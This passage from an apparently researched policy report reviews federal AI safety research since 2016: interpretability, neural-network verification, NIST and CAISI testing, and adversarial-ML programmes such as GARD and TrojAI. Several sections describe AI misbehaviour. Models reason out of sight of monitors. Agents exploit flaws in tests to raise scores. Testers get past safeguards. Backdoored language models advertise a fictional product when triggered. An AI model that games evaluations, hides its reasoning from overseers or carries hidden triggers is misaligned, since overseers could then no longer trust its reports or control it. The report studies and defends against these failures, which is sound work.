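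The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is the best-known critic of this belief. According to Phillips and colleagues, she argues that such a trade-off is not inevitable and that in many cases a readable model can replace an opaque one without loss of accuracy. They also list newer kinds of decision trees and rule lists that are often more accurate than the basic versions. If Rudin is right about a hospital's risk scores, the hospital gains nothing by choosing an opaque model and then paying for a tool to explain it.

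Readable models are not always easy to use. In an experiment with models of house prices, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that showing people less of a model could help them predict its output better, perhaps because the full version overwhelmed them. A decision tree with ten thousand branches would have the same problem.

The other reply is that Rudin's argument is much harder to apply to language models. Barez and colleagues review several attempts to design more readable networks. Training with most connections set to zero produces smaller circuits but is unstable and hard to scale up. Another design replaces the fixed numbers on connections with curves that researchers can plot and inspect, but nobody has shown convincingly that it works at the size of a large language model. In the most encouraging result, researchers took a trained model and made its attention, the mechanism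 by which it draws on earlier words, much sparser while keeping its performance close to the original.

The task force's claim was therefore reasonable for the basic decision trees it mentioned, but wrong as a general rule. For large language models, the most widely used AI systems in 2026, it is still unknown how much performance, if any, would be lost by making them readable, because nobody has built a fully readable model that performs as well.

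### Interpretability in 2025 and 2026

Language models seem to have given the task force only part of what it wanted. Many of them write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can ask them to explain almost anything. By NIST's principles, this text is often meaningful but not necessarily accurate, and the gap between the two may be growing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the reasoning. OpenAI has also found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

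This has made the study of internals more urgent. Lindsey's team at Anthropic used to aim mainly to understand fully how neural networks work. In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that the team had shifted toward research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now tries to detect misaligned behaviour that a model does not reveal in its written reasoning, and to trace the causes of incidents such as AI systems' attacks on real computer systems.

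Researchers at the start-up Goodfire are more optimistic about full understanding. One obstacle has been that a single neuron often responds to several apparently unrelated things, which led many researchers to study combinations of neurons instead. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in a blog post that researchers had misread such neurons. His example was a neuron in an early image-recognition network that responded to both cars and cats. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised a report by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata found that the neuron was responding to a V shape common to both.

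The same report quoted two sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford University regarded the post as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understood less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Goodfire published more evidence in November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will respond, which is evidence that the idea was more than a hunch. If the finding holds for the largest models, it would also weaken the supposed trade-off, since accurate networks would be more readable than people thought. But a list of what each neuron does does not yet explain how millions of them produce a decision.

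Barez and colleagues report that researchers can extract recognisable features from large models, find circuits for particular tasks and change a model's behaviour by intervening inside it. However, they caution that these methods are hard to scale to the most advanced models, and they call the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer "largely untested".

Many methods study a simpler copy of a model instead of the model itself. Two networks can give the same outputs through different internal steps, so a copy may lack a mechanism that the original has. If researchers find no circuit for deception in the copy, they cannot conclude that the original has none. A safety inspector who relied on that result would make the same mistake as an auditor who trusted a misleading LIME explanation.

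Companies' interest in interpretability research complicates the plan's premise that industry would neglect research of general benefit. Anthropic has its own interpretability team, and OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. Companies will pay to understand models they need to control. The premise fits slower work better. Anthropic's move toward results within 18 months suggests that public money could still add most in the search for a complete understanding of models, and the 2025 AI Action Plan called for federal investment in interpretability.

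## What came of the call for verification and validation?

Strategy 4 called for new methods of checking AI systems. Researchers, many of them federally funded, have since learned to prove that small neural networks have particular safety properties. Nobody can prove anything comparable about a large language model, so the government turned to testing those models. It assigned the testing to a NIST institute that has had three names since 2023. In November 2026, the Associated Press reported that the institute had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

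### What the task force asked for

NITRD's task force defined verification as establishing that a system meets its formal specifications, and validation as establishing that it meets the user's operational needs. For example, an insulin pump's specification might limit it to two units an hour. An engineer who proves that the software can never exceed this rate has verified the pump. If a patient needs three units with a meal, the pump fails validation even though the proof is correct.

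The task force accepted that designers of systems that run by themselves for long periods might not foresee every condition. It therefore wanted three further abilities:

- **Assessment:** determining whether the system is malfunctioning, perhaps because conditions are outside the expected range.
- **Diagnosis:** determining the cause.
- **Repair:** adjusting the system to deal with the malfunction.

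Some systems might have to do all of this themselves. That is hard to reconcile with the strategy's opening demand for assurance before widespread use, because designers cannot fully check a system in advance if they expect it to need repairs in unforeseen conditions.

NASA's anomaly detector, the Inductive Monitoring System, was the showcase for this aim. Engineers had usually compared equipment with a model of how it should work, but NASA found such methods inadequate. The new system learned from records of normal operation by grouping sensor readings that occurred together and storing each group as a set of ranges.

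For example, a pump might normally run either at a pressure of 30–35 and a temperature of 80–90, or at 50–55 and 110–120. A pressure of 52 with a temperature of 85 would pass separate checks, since each number is sometimes normal. The monitor would flag it because the combination fits neither group. On the C-130 transport plane, the software predicted failures in a valve that switches air flow between engines.

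This is mostly assessment, because knowing which readings are odd helps an engineer diagnose a fault, but the engineer still has to repair it. The method also depends on its records, so the monitor would treat a fault as normal if it was already present when NASA collected them.

### Why learned systems are hard to verify

Pullum writes in *Verification and Validation of Systems in Which AI is a Key Element* that the definitions of verification and validation do not change when a system contains AI. Engineers treat the AI part as a subsystem and check both it and its connections to the rest of the system, but the usual methods are not enough.

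One reason is that there is often no written specification. An engineer can specify a car's braking distance in metres, but nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, so developers train a network on labelled photographs instead. The labels give the correct answer only for those photographs. Engineers can write partial specifications, for instance that a slight change in brightness must never change the label, but a network could meet that requirement and still miss pedestrians.

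The other reason is the number of possible inputs. An image of 28 by 28 pixels, each either black or white, has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible versions, or about 10²³⁶. Ordinary programs can also have enormous numbers of inputs, but a tester can read the code to find where it branches and try a few inputs for each branch. A tester can't choose inputs this way by reading the numbers inside a trained network, and two nearly identical images can get different labels.

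Some researchers doubted that proof was the right goal. Responding to NITRD's request for comments, *Update to the 2016 National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2018), Yolanda Gil of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence argued that formal verification was limiting for systems that adapt, plan and learn.

### A proof by interval bounds

It is possible to check infinitely many inputs at once by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. Many neural networks consist largely of units called ReLUs. ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Here is a very small network with one input, x, and one output, y:

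y = ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2x)

Suppose x is a sensor reading between 0.4 and 0.6, and the specification requires that y never exceed 0.3. The simplest proof attempt goes as follows:

1. 2x − 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so ReLU(2x − 1) lies between 0 and 0.2.
2. 1 − 2x also lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so ReLU(1 − 2x) lies between 0 and 0.2.
3. The sum therefore lies between 0 and 0.4.

The attempt fails because the bound of 0.4 is above the limit, but the network does meet the specification. Its true maximum is 0.2, reached at x = 0.4 and x = 0.6. The calculation allowed both units to reach 0.2 together, which cannot happen because whenever one is positive the other is 0. The bound is correct but too loose to be useful, and it is not evidence of a fault.

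Splitting the range at 0.5 solves the problem:

| Range of x | ReLU(2x − 1) | ReLU(1 − 2x) | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.2 | 0 | 0 to 0.2 |

The two rows cover every possible x, so y never exceeds 0.2 and the specification holds.

This precision required doing the calculation twice. In a larger network, every unit that might be on or off can require its own split, which can double the number of cases. Twenty such units can give about a million cases, and three hundred can give about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Good software avoids most of the splits, but no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case.

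Large language models are harder to verify. They have far more units, and the ranges tend to widen from layer to layer until the bounds are useless. The missing specification also becomes a problem again, because a requirement such as "never helps anyone build a weapon" is hard to write as a formula, unlike a limit such as "y never exceeds 0.3".

### Proofs about a collision-avoidance system

The best-known early proofs concern ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. It belongs to a family of systems developed by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and Amodei and colleagues had praised earlier work that verified a system of this kind. ACAS Xu looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, a lot for an aircraft's computer. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks, totaling less than three megabytes, to imitate the table. But the networks only approximated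 the table, so checking the table no longer guaranteed the system's advice.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to check the networks directly. Each network had 300 ReLUs and took five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. Its five outputs were scores for a weak left turn, a strong left turn, a weak right turn, a strong right turn and no action. The researchers wrote ten properties as formulas. One was that the network should advise a strong right turn if another aircraft is close and approaching from the left.

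Their program starts by allowing values that don't satisfy the ReLU function, then corrects them one at a time, splitting a unit into its two cases only when it has to. It proved many of the properties, found inputs that violated others, and ran out of time on some. Each violating input is also useful because it gives engineers an exact encounter to examine. The researchers also proved that the general verification problem is NP-complete, which is the formal reason to expect that some networks will always be too slow to check.

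The methods soon improved. In *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) used interval bounds and split the input ranges, much as in the example above. They also tracked how each unit depends on the inputs, which tightens the bounds. Their program, ReluVal, was 200 times faster than Reluplex on average. In under four hours, it proved a property that Reluplex had failed to settle in more than five days. The Reluplex group released a successor, Marabou, in 2019.

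ACAS Xu was an unusually favourable case for verification. Halving the range of each of its five inputs gives only 32 boxes to check, whereas doing the same for every pixel of the 784-pixel image gives 2⁷⁸⁴. Experts also knew what good advice looked like, because the networks were copying a table that people had designed. The proofs covered only the networks, not faulty sensors or what happens over the next minute if a drone follows the advice.

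### Assurance while a system runs

DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, launched in 2017, dealt with whole machines, such as vehicles and aircraft, that contain parts built with machine learning. Its central idea was "continual assurance", which meant that engineers would make a safety case when they designed a machine, then keep checking and updating the case while the machine operated. This is close to the task force's idea of self-assessment.

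One case study involved an experimental Boeing system that used a neural network and a camera to keep a taxiing plane on the centreline of a runway. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System with VerifAI*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) described a range of conditions, including the time of day and the weather, and used software to search for failures of the system in a flight simulator. In some runs the plane strayed far from the centreline or left the runway. The researchers worked out the causes and retrained the network, which removed several kinds of failure. This did not prove the new version safe, because a search of this kind cannot show that no faults remain.

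Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, built a monitor that checks a system while it runs. It measures how much each new camera image differs from the network's training images, and raises an alarm if a series of images is stranger than almost all of the training images. In a driving simulator, the monitor gave few false alarms and reacted quickly. It works on the same principle as NASA's detector, but it monitors an AI system. An alarm helps only if the car can then do something safe, such as slow down or hand over to an attentive driver.

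NSF announced its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme in 2023. Applicants had to state their safety guarantees precisely, for the complete system rather than just its learned part, and support them with mathematical proof or analysis backed by experiments. NSF acknowledged that a guarantee for all possible inputs might be impossible, so it allowed researchers to establish guarantees on systematically generated data instead, provided that the conditions were realistic and suitably pessimistic. It also invited work on detecting unexpected behaviour after release and on inspecting a model's internal logic. The first eleven projects, announced that November, included research on autonomous driving, reinforcement learning and the theory of generative AI safety.

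These requirements were much more concrete than anything in Strategy 4, and an NSF reviewer could have used them to reject a proposal. But NSF funded methods, and neither programme proved that a leading language model is safe.

Most of this work had at least some federal support:

| Work | Federal funders | Other funders |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | FAA | Intel |
| ReluVal | NSF, Office of Naval Research | Google |
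| Marabou | DARPA, NSF, FAA | Companies and Israeli research funders |
| Assured Autonomy | DARPA | None |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | NSF | Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation |

It is harder to say how much of this work the 2016 plan caused. The FAA was developing its collision-avoidance systems well before the plan, and Reluplex appeared only a few months after it. The DARPA and NSF programmes came later and fit the plan's wording better, but both agencies had helped write that wording.

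### The turn from proof to testing

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, as Congress had directed in a 2020 law. The framework is voluntary and applies to any organisation that builds or uses AI. It has four functions: *govern* (assign responsibility), *map* (work out the context and what could go wrong), *measure* (test for those risks) and *manage* (decide what to do about them). In the framework, NIST recommends test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) throughout a system's life.

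NIST's framework made verification and validation usable for organisations that could never prove mathematically how their software would behave. A hospital, for example, can measure how often a diagnostic tool is wrong for its own patients. But NIST left each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate, so a company can follow the framework carefully and still release a system that others would consider unsafe.

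NIST has since tried to make the tests themselves more reliable. In 2026 it published a draft of the TEVV-Athlon Framework, a four-stage method for designing evaluations around an organisation's own objectives (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, 2026). This suits validation because users' needs differ. Another NIST draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, covers automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks for models. In it, NIST wrote that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

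A benchmark score can easily mislead. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. If a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 90%. If those questions are a random sample, its accuracy on the larger population could plausibly be between about 84% and 96%. If the questions were in its training data, the score may be a poor guide to its accuracy on new ones. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation deals with that problem by grading models on data that developers have not seen (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, July 2026).

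This progress has been slow. In 2016, the task force asked for standards on safety and metrics for risk. Ten years later, a NIST report on how to judge AI standards still lists methods and metrics for test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) among the subjects that urgently need standards.

### The federal testing institute

#### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute at an international summit in Britain in November 2023 and placed it within NIST. Elizabeth Kelly became its director in February 2024, and more than 280 organisations had joined its consortium by the end of that year, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models before and after release.

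That was the closest the government had come to the assurance Strategy 4 called for. In one of the first tests, the institute and its British counterpart examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American testers got around most of the safeguards they examined. The institutes published their findings in November 2024, about four weeks after Anthropic released the model, so the public could not have used them to judge beforehand whether the release was wise.

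In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Under an order issued in September 2026, official documents should refer to AI as "super intelligence" (Walker, 2026, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*). By October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The centre's job changed along with its name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main government contact for testing, in which developers take part voluntarily. Its evaluations focus on "demonstrable risks" to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models and is meant to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. A March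 presentation by NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre, including the adoption of American AI and competition with China. Support for the secure deployment of American AI was the area closest to Strategy 4.

The narrower focus helps because a test for hacking ability is easier to design than a test for safety in general. But it leaves out much of what worried the task force, such as a system that pursues the wrong goal or confuses its operator.

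#### What it has published

The centre's best-known public evaluations since 2025 are of Chinese models:

- **DeepSeek's models, 2025.** They were behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.
- **Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025.** NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* covered hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics. The model was the most capable from a Chinese developer when it came out, but still behind the leading American ones.
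- **DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026.** NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put it about eight months behind the frontier.
- **GLM-5.2, July 2026.** CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, meaning a model that anyone can download and run. Its overall abilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

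CAISI and the British institute also published a preliminary assessment of the hacking abilities of another Chinese model, Kimi K3.

The centre compares models on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points higher has about a 91% chance. This is a sensible way to track which models are ahead, but a high score does not make a model safe, and a high score on hacking tasks may mean it is less safe.

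NIST (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 seemed potentially more resistant to manipulation than other Chinese open-weight models, but added that people who run such a model on their own computers can get around its safeguards. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, so by the date of CAISI's assessment, 8 July, nobody could have recalled every copy.

It is also unclear who acts on the findings. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) found no public record of how agencies use them in purchasing or in protecting critical infrastructure. According to NIST's list of AI news, CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, to support evaluations during procurement. This gives agencies at least one way to use the findings in purchasing. Strategy 6 had suggested using government purchasing in a similar way.

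The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) keeps its work on American models confidential. In 2026 it reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it by 10 September, CBS News reported.

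#### Questions about its independence

In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the OSTP director, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The Commerce Secretary had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the centre.

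Garance Burke of the Associated Press added detail on 8 November in a report that ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials told Burke anonymously that CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had hired and fired a director within days in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. In August, members of Congress began asking why it had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed.

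Critics told Burke they worried that the White House might change or play down findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the President could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be right. Burke did not report a case of anyone altering a result, so for now the concern is about the arrangement itself. But if the centre does not publish its results, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has interfered with them.

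The centre still publishes some material. On 24 November it released a draft guide to measuring uplift, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and asked for comments by 22 February 2027. Uplift is the extra ability that people gain from an AI system, for example in making a weapon. The guide is useful to other testers, but it does not tell the public how any particular model performed.

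### Testing as assurance before use

People trust many machines that nobody has proved safe. Burke's report compares AI testing with car safety, where federal researchers crash cars into walls, publish the data and set national standards. Strategy 4 called for assurance rather than certainty, so good tests could in principle be enough.

One limit on testing is statistical. If a tester tries 3,000 randomly chosen requests and sees no dangerous answer, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. For a service that handles 100 million requests a day, that allows up to about 100,000 dangerous answers. More tests lower the figure, but only for requests like those in the sample, and real requests can differ because users find new uses for a model and attackers look for its weak points. A NIST scientist proved in 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every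 possible prompt.

Crash tests also work because a car does not behave differently when tested. AI agents can exploit flaws in a test to get a better score, and a post on CAISI's research blog discusses this kind of cheating. A low score can be misleading too, since a more skilful tester might have got better performance from the model.

Testing gives the strongest assurance when a model lacks a dangerous ability. If experts try hard for weeks to get useful help with a biological weapon and fail, that is good evidence that a novice will fail too. This evidence disappears as models improve and become able to give that help. Safety then depends on a model's safeguards and behaviour, and testers have to show that it will almost never give the help, which is much harder.

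Testing can justify limited claims about a particular model and particular risks, but not the general assurance that Strategy 4 called for. The 2023 update acknowledged part of this difficulty by asking how much testing is enough. Even limited claims would be more useful if the tests came before release, the results were public and someone had to act on them. CAISI has no power to stop the release of a model that fails its tests, whereas a car that fails a federal safety standard cannot legally be sold.

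## What came of the call to secure AI against attack?

An AI system that passes every ordinary test can still fail under deliberate attack, so NITRD's task force treated attacks as a separate problem from accidents. Three federal programmes announced in 2018 and 2019 worked on defending against attacks. Their researchers built public tools for testing defences and learned to detect some kinds of tampering in finished models, but nobody has a general defence, and large language models have made one harder to build.

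### Accidents and attacks

The task force wanted AI in critical systems to be robust to accidents and secure against "a wide range of intentional cyber attacks". The two aims need different tests. Glare and rain affect a car's camera by chance, so an engineer can estimate how often they will cause a mistake. An attacker searches for an input that causes a mistake and then uses it repeatedly, which can make an otherwise very rare failure common.

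NITRD named "adversarial machine learning" as a key research area. This is the study of how far people can compromise AI systems by contaminating their training data, modifying their algorithms, or subtly changing an object so that a system fails to identify it. The task force gave the example of a prosthetic that fools facial recognition. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University did something similar in 2016 with specially designed glasses, according to GCN's *Hardening algorithms against adversarial AI* (2018).

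The task force cited DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge as its example of government work. The contest was relevant to autonomous cyber defence but had little to do with adversarial machine learning. An AI agent could do well in it by countering cyber attacks on other software and still be easy to sabotage through its own training data.

### Four classes of attack

- **Adversarial examples** are inputs that someone has changed slightly and on purpose so that a model gets them wrong. DARPA (2019) described a stop sign with visual alterations that a self-driving car's software read as a 45 mph speed limit. A human driver would have had no trouble with the sign.
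- **Data poisoning** corrupts the training data so that the trained model misbehaves. For example, an attacker might add misleading files to the data for a malware filter so that it lets real malware through.
- **Trojans**, or backdoors, are hidden behaviours that appear only when a chosen trigger is present. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* gives the example of a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians, but treats anyone with a military patch as a civilian. Attackers often plant trojans by poisoning data, but they can also edit a model directly.
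- **Model inversion** recovers private training data from a model's outputs or parameters. The model may work perfectly, and the harm falls on the people whose data trained it.

Researchers have sometimes used different names for these attacks, which makes it hard to compare defences or write clear requirements into contracts. NIST (2025) published a taxonomy and glossary to give the field a common language. It covers evasion (the usual term for attacks with adversarial examples), poisoning, privacy breaches and attacks on language models. It also describes ways to reduce the damage from each attack, and NIST intends it as a basis for later standards.

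### Why tiny changes add up

An adversarial change can be too small for a person to notice. A simple linear model shows how this is possible. Suppose a program multiplies each of an image's 1,000 pixel values by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀

The pixel values run from 0 to 1, and every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. The program reports a stop sign if the score is above zero, and one photograph of a stop sign scores 0.6.

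An attacker who knows the weights changes each pixel by 0.01, lowering those with positive weights and raising those with negative weights. Each change reduces the score by only 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, but 1,000 of them reduce it by 1.0, from 0.6 to −0.4, and the program no longer reports a stop sign.

Random noise of the same size would typically move the total score by only about 0.03, because some changes would raise it and others would lower it, so they would mostly cancel out. A tester who tried thousands of slightly noisy photographs would conclude that the program was very reliable. Many deep networks behave almost linearly when their inputs change only slightly, so small changes can add up in them too.

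The same arithmetic guarantees that the score cannot fall below zero if no pixel changes by more than 0.006, because the score can then move by at most 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.006 = 0.6. Verification tools such as ReluVal can prove similar guarantees for small neural networks.

These guarantees are a real achievement, but they cover only the kind of change the researcher specified. An attacker can instead choose a sticker, which changes a few pixels a lot. If the sticker shifts 50 pixels by 0.2 each in the worst direction, the score again falls by 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.0, and the guarantee does not apply because 0.2 is far above the limit of 0.006.

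### GARD: defences against deception

In the 2019 update, the National Science and Technology Council named DARPA's GARD and IARPA's TrojAI and SAILS as new programmes to combat attacks on AI. A link to the 2016 plan is plausible because both agencies had members on its task force, which IARPA's director co-chaired.

DARPA announced its Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme in February 2019, when most defences worked only against particular attacks their designers had anticipated. DARPA wanted a theory of why machine learning is vulnerable and defences that would withstand broad categories of attack. Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology led one of the teams in a four-year project.

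GARD was most distinctive in how it tested defences. DARPA's *GARD* criticises the usual measures of robustness as simplistic and possibly irrelevant to security. GARD's researchers instead tested defences in scenarios, using a virtual platform called Armory. When DARPA (2021) released the tools, it explained that a researcher can run a defence against known attacks, then change the scenario to see whether the defence still works. For instance, a defence that blurs images might remove a faint pattern but leave a large sticker intact, and a test with only faint patterns would miss this weakness.

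The researchers also released a library of attacks and defences, a dataset for testing physical patches against software that detects objects, and a set of "test dummies", which are sample defences based on common ideas. In March 2024, DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reported that DARPA had passed GARD's technology to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.

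DARPA's summary of the programme lists the tools but gives no figures on how well the new defences worked. On the public evidence, GARD made it easier to discover that a defence fails, which falls well short of the guarantee in the programme's name. Discovering failures is still useful, because developers who test only against weak attacks can easily believe their systems are safe.

### TrojAI: finding hidden behaviour

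IARPA set up TrojAI to find out whether the recipient of a finished model can tell if it contains a trojan. An agency that buys or downloads a model often cannot see its training data, so the research teams had to work mainly from the model itself. The programme began in 2020, and IARPA extended it in 2022 to include removing trojans. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes in detail what worked and what did not.

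#### How NIST tested the detectors

NIST and its partners trained 19,264 models for the tests, about half of them with trojans. Each round of tests covered one kind of AI. In an example from the object detection rounds, a patch on a zebra made a model miss that zebra but find all the others in the picture. In a later round, language models with trojans answered the user's question correctly and then advertised a fictional product.

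For each round, NIST released some models for the teams to study and kept others secret. The teams submitted their detectors as software packages, which NIST ran on the secret models without an internet connection so that researchers could not examine those models by hand. In many rounds, NIST also held back a third set of models to check whether a team had tuned its detector to the test through repeated submissions.

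The teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast but much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion reconstructs an input that would set off the hidden behaviour. It needs far more computing power but was arguably more successful, especially as the models grew.

#### What the detectors achieved

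The main measure was a score called AUC. It is the chance that a detector will rate a randomly chosen model with a trojan as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. These are the best scores that Reese and colleagues list for trigger inversion in six of the rounds:

| Type of model | Date of round | Models in secret test set | Best AUC |
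|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 |
| Sentiment of a text | March 2021 | 504 | 0.95 |
| Object detection | August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 |
| Agents in a simple simulated world | July 2023 | 238 | 1.00 |
| Detection of malicious network traffic | February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |

These results show that trojans leave traces that software can find, often without any knowledge of the trigger. The perfect score for language models is weaker evidence, because the test set had only 12 models and their trojans used fixed phrases. A model would often output the rest of its trigger phrase when given the first word, which made the trojans easy to find.

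Weaker trojans were sometimes much harder to detect. The official test of language models included only trojans that worked more than 95% of the time. Reese and colleagues also describe a test on 12 models whose trojans worked less often. Four detectors that had scored perfectly on the official test did worse on these models, and the worst result was close to guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, though, most detectors did almost as well on weak trojans as on strong ones.

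An attacker may not need a strong trojan. If a trojan works 30% of the time and the attacker can try it ten times, the chance of at least one success is about 97%.

The even split between clean and tampered models also made the test easier than real use. A detector might catch 90% of trojans and wrongly flag 10% of clean models. If half of all models had trojans, nine out of ten of its alarms would be correct. But if only 1 in 1,000 models on a public website had a trojan, checking 10,000 models would catch 9 of the 10 trojans and raise 999 false alarms. Screening that website would require a detector with a far lower false alarm rate.

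False alarms were a persistent problem in TrojAI. Some came from "natural trojans", which are shortcuts that a model learns from its data without any attacker. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may rely on the grass to recognise a cow. Someone could exploit that weakness just as they could a planted one, so these alarms may still be useful to a developer, even though they do not show that anyone has tampered with the model.

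Detectors also tended to work only on the kind of AI they were built for. A method for images usually needed substantial changes before it worked on text, and some detectors did poorly even on image models from other rounds.

#### Removing a trojan

An organisation that finds a trojan in an expensive model may want to repair the model rather than discard it. TrojAI scored repairs by fidelity, which is the share of the trojan's success rate that the repair removes multiplied by the share of the model's normal accuracy that it keeps. Suppose a repair cuts a trojan's success rate from 90% to 18% and the model's accuracy from 80% to 76%. It removes 80% of the trojan's success and keeps 95% of the accuracy, so its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76.

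Even with a high score, the trojan in this example still works nearly one time in five. In practice, the defender often does not know the trigger and so cannot measure how much of the trojan remains. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved scientific problem.

Before TrojAI ended, its manager claimed that it had made a "massive scientific impact", according to AFCEA's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*. The final report partly supports this claim. Researchers around the world have used the programme's public models to develop new methods, but Reese and colleagues had hoped to involve outside researchers more. They also wrote that TrojAI felt as if it was "ending too soon".

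### SAILS: keeping training data private

IARPA's SAILS program (Secure, Assured, Intelligent Learning Systems) dealt with attacks on privacy. IARPA wanted to know whether developers could build models that would not reveal sensitive information even under attack. It posted a draft call for proposals on 11 December 2018 (Intelligence Community News, *IARPA posts new BAA for SAILS program*).

The programme covered two attacks, model inversion and membership inference, according to Route Fifty's *IARPA seeks to plug privacy holes in AI* (2019). In membership inference, an attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. This can be harmful even if the attacker recovers nothing else. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with HIV, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the data also learns the diagnosis.

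*Machine Learning is a Leaky Black Box* (Kegelmeyer, Wendt and Safta, 2019) listed leaks of information through a model's parameters and through its answers, as well as cases where a model accidentally memorises training data.

IARPA does not appear to have published a final report on SAILS or any measured results. It announced the programme's goal, but its announcements don't show whether anyone built a model that met it, how the teams tested their work or when the programme ended. SAILS is therefore the hardest of the three programmes to assess, although its subject has become more important as companies train language models on huge collections of text that include personal information.

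### Were the attacks realistic?

In 2022, when OSTP asked for comments on updating the plan, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) criticized this field of research and recommended more work on attacks "more likely to resemble real-world threat scenarios". It also recommended funding work on software vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain, meaning the code, data and models that developers get from others.

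The linear example supports the objection, because the attacker there knew all 1,000 weights and controlled every pixel. Someone who wants to fool a military drone probably has neither advantage, and the drone sees its target from changing angles and in changing light. An attacker may also have easier options that require no knowledge of how neural networks make mistakes, such as stealing a password or hiding ordinary malware in a file that contains a model. Reese and colleagues cite a 2024 news report of about 100 models with malicious code on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

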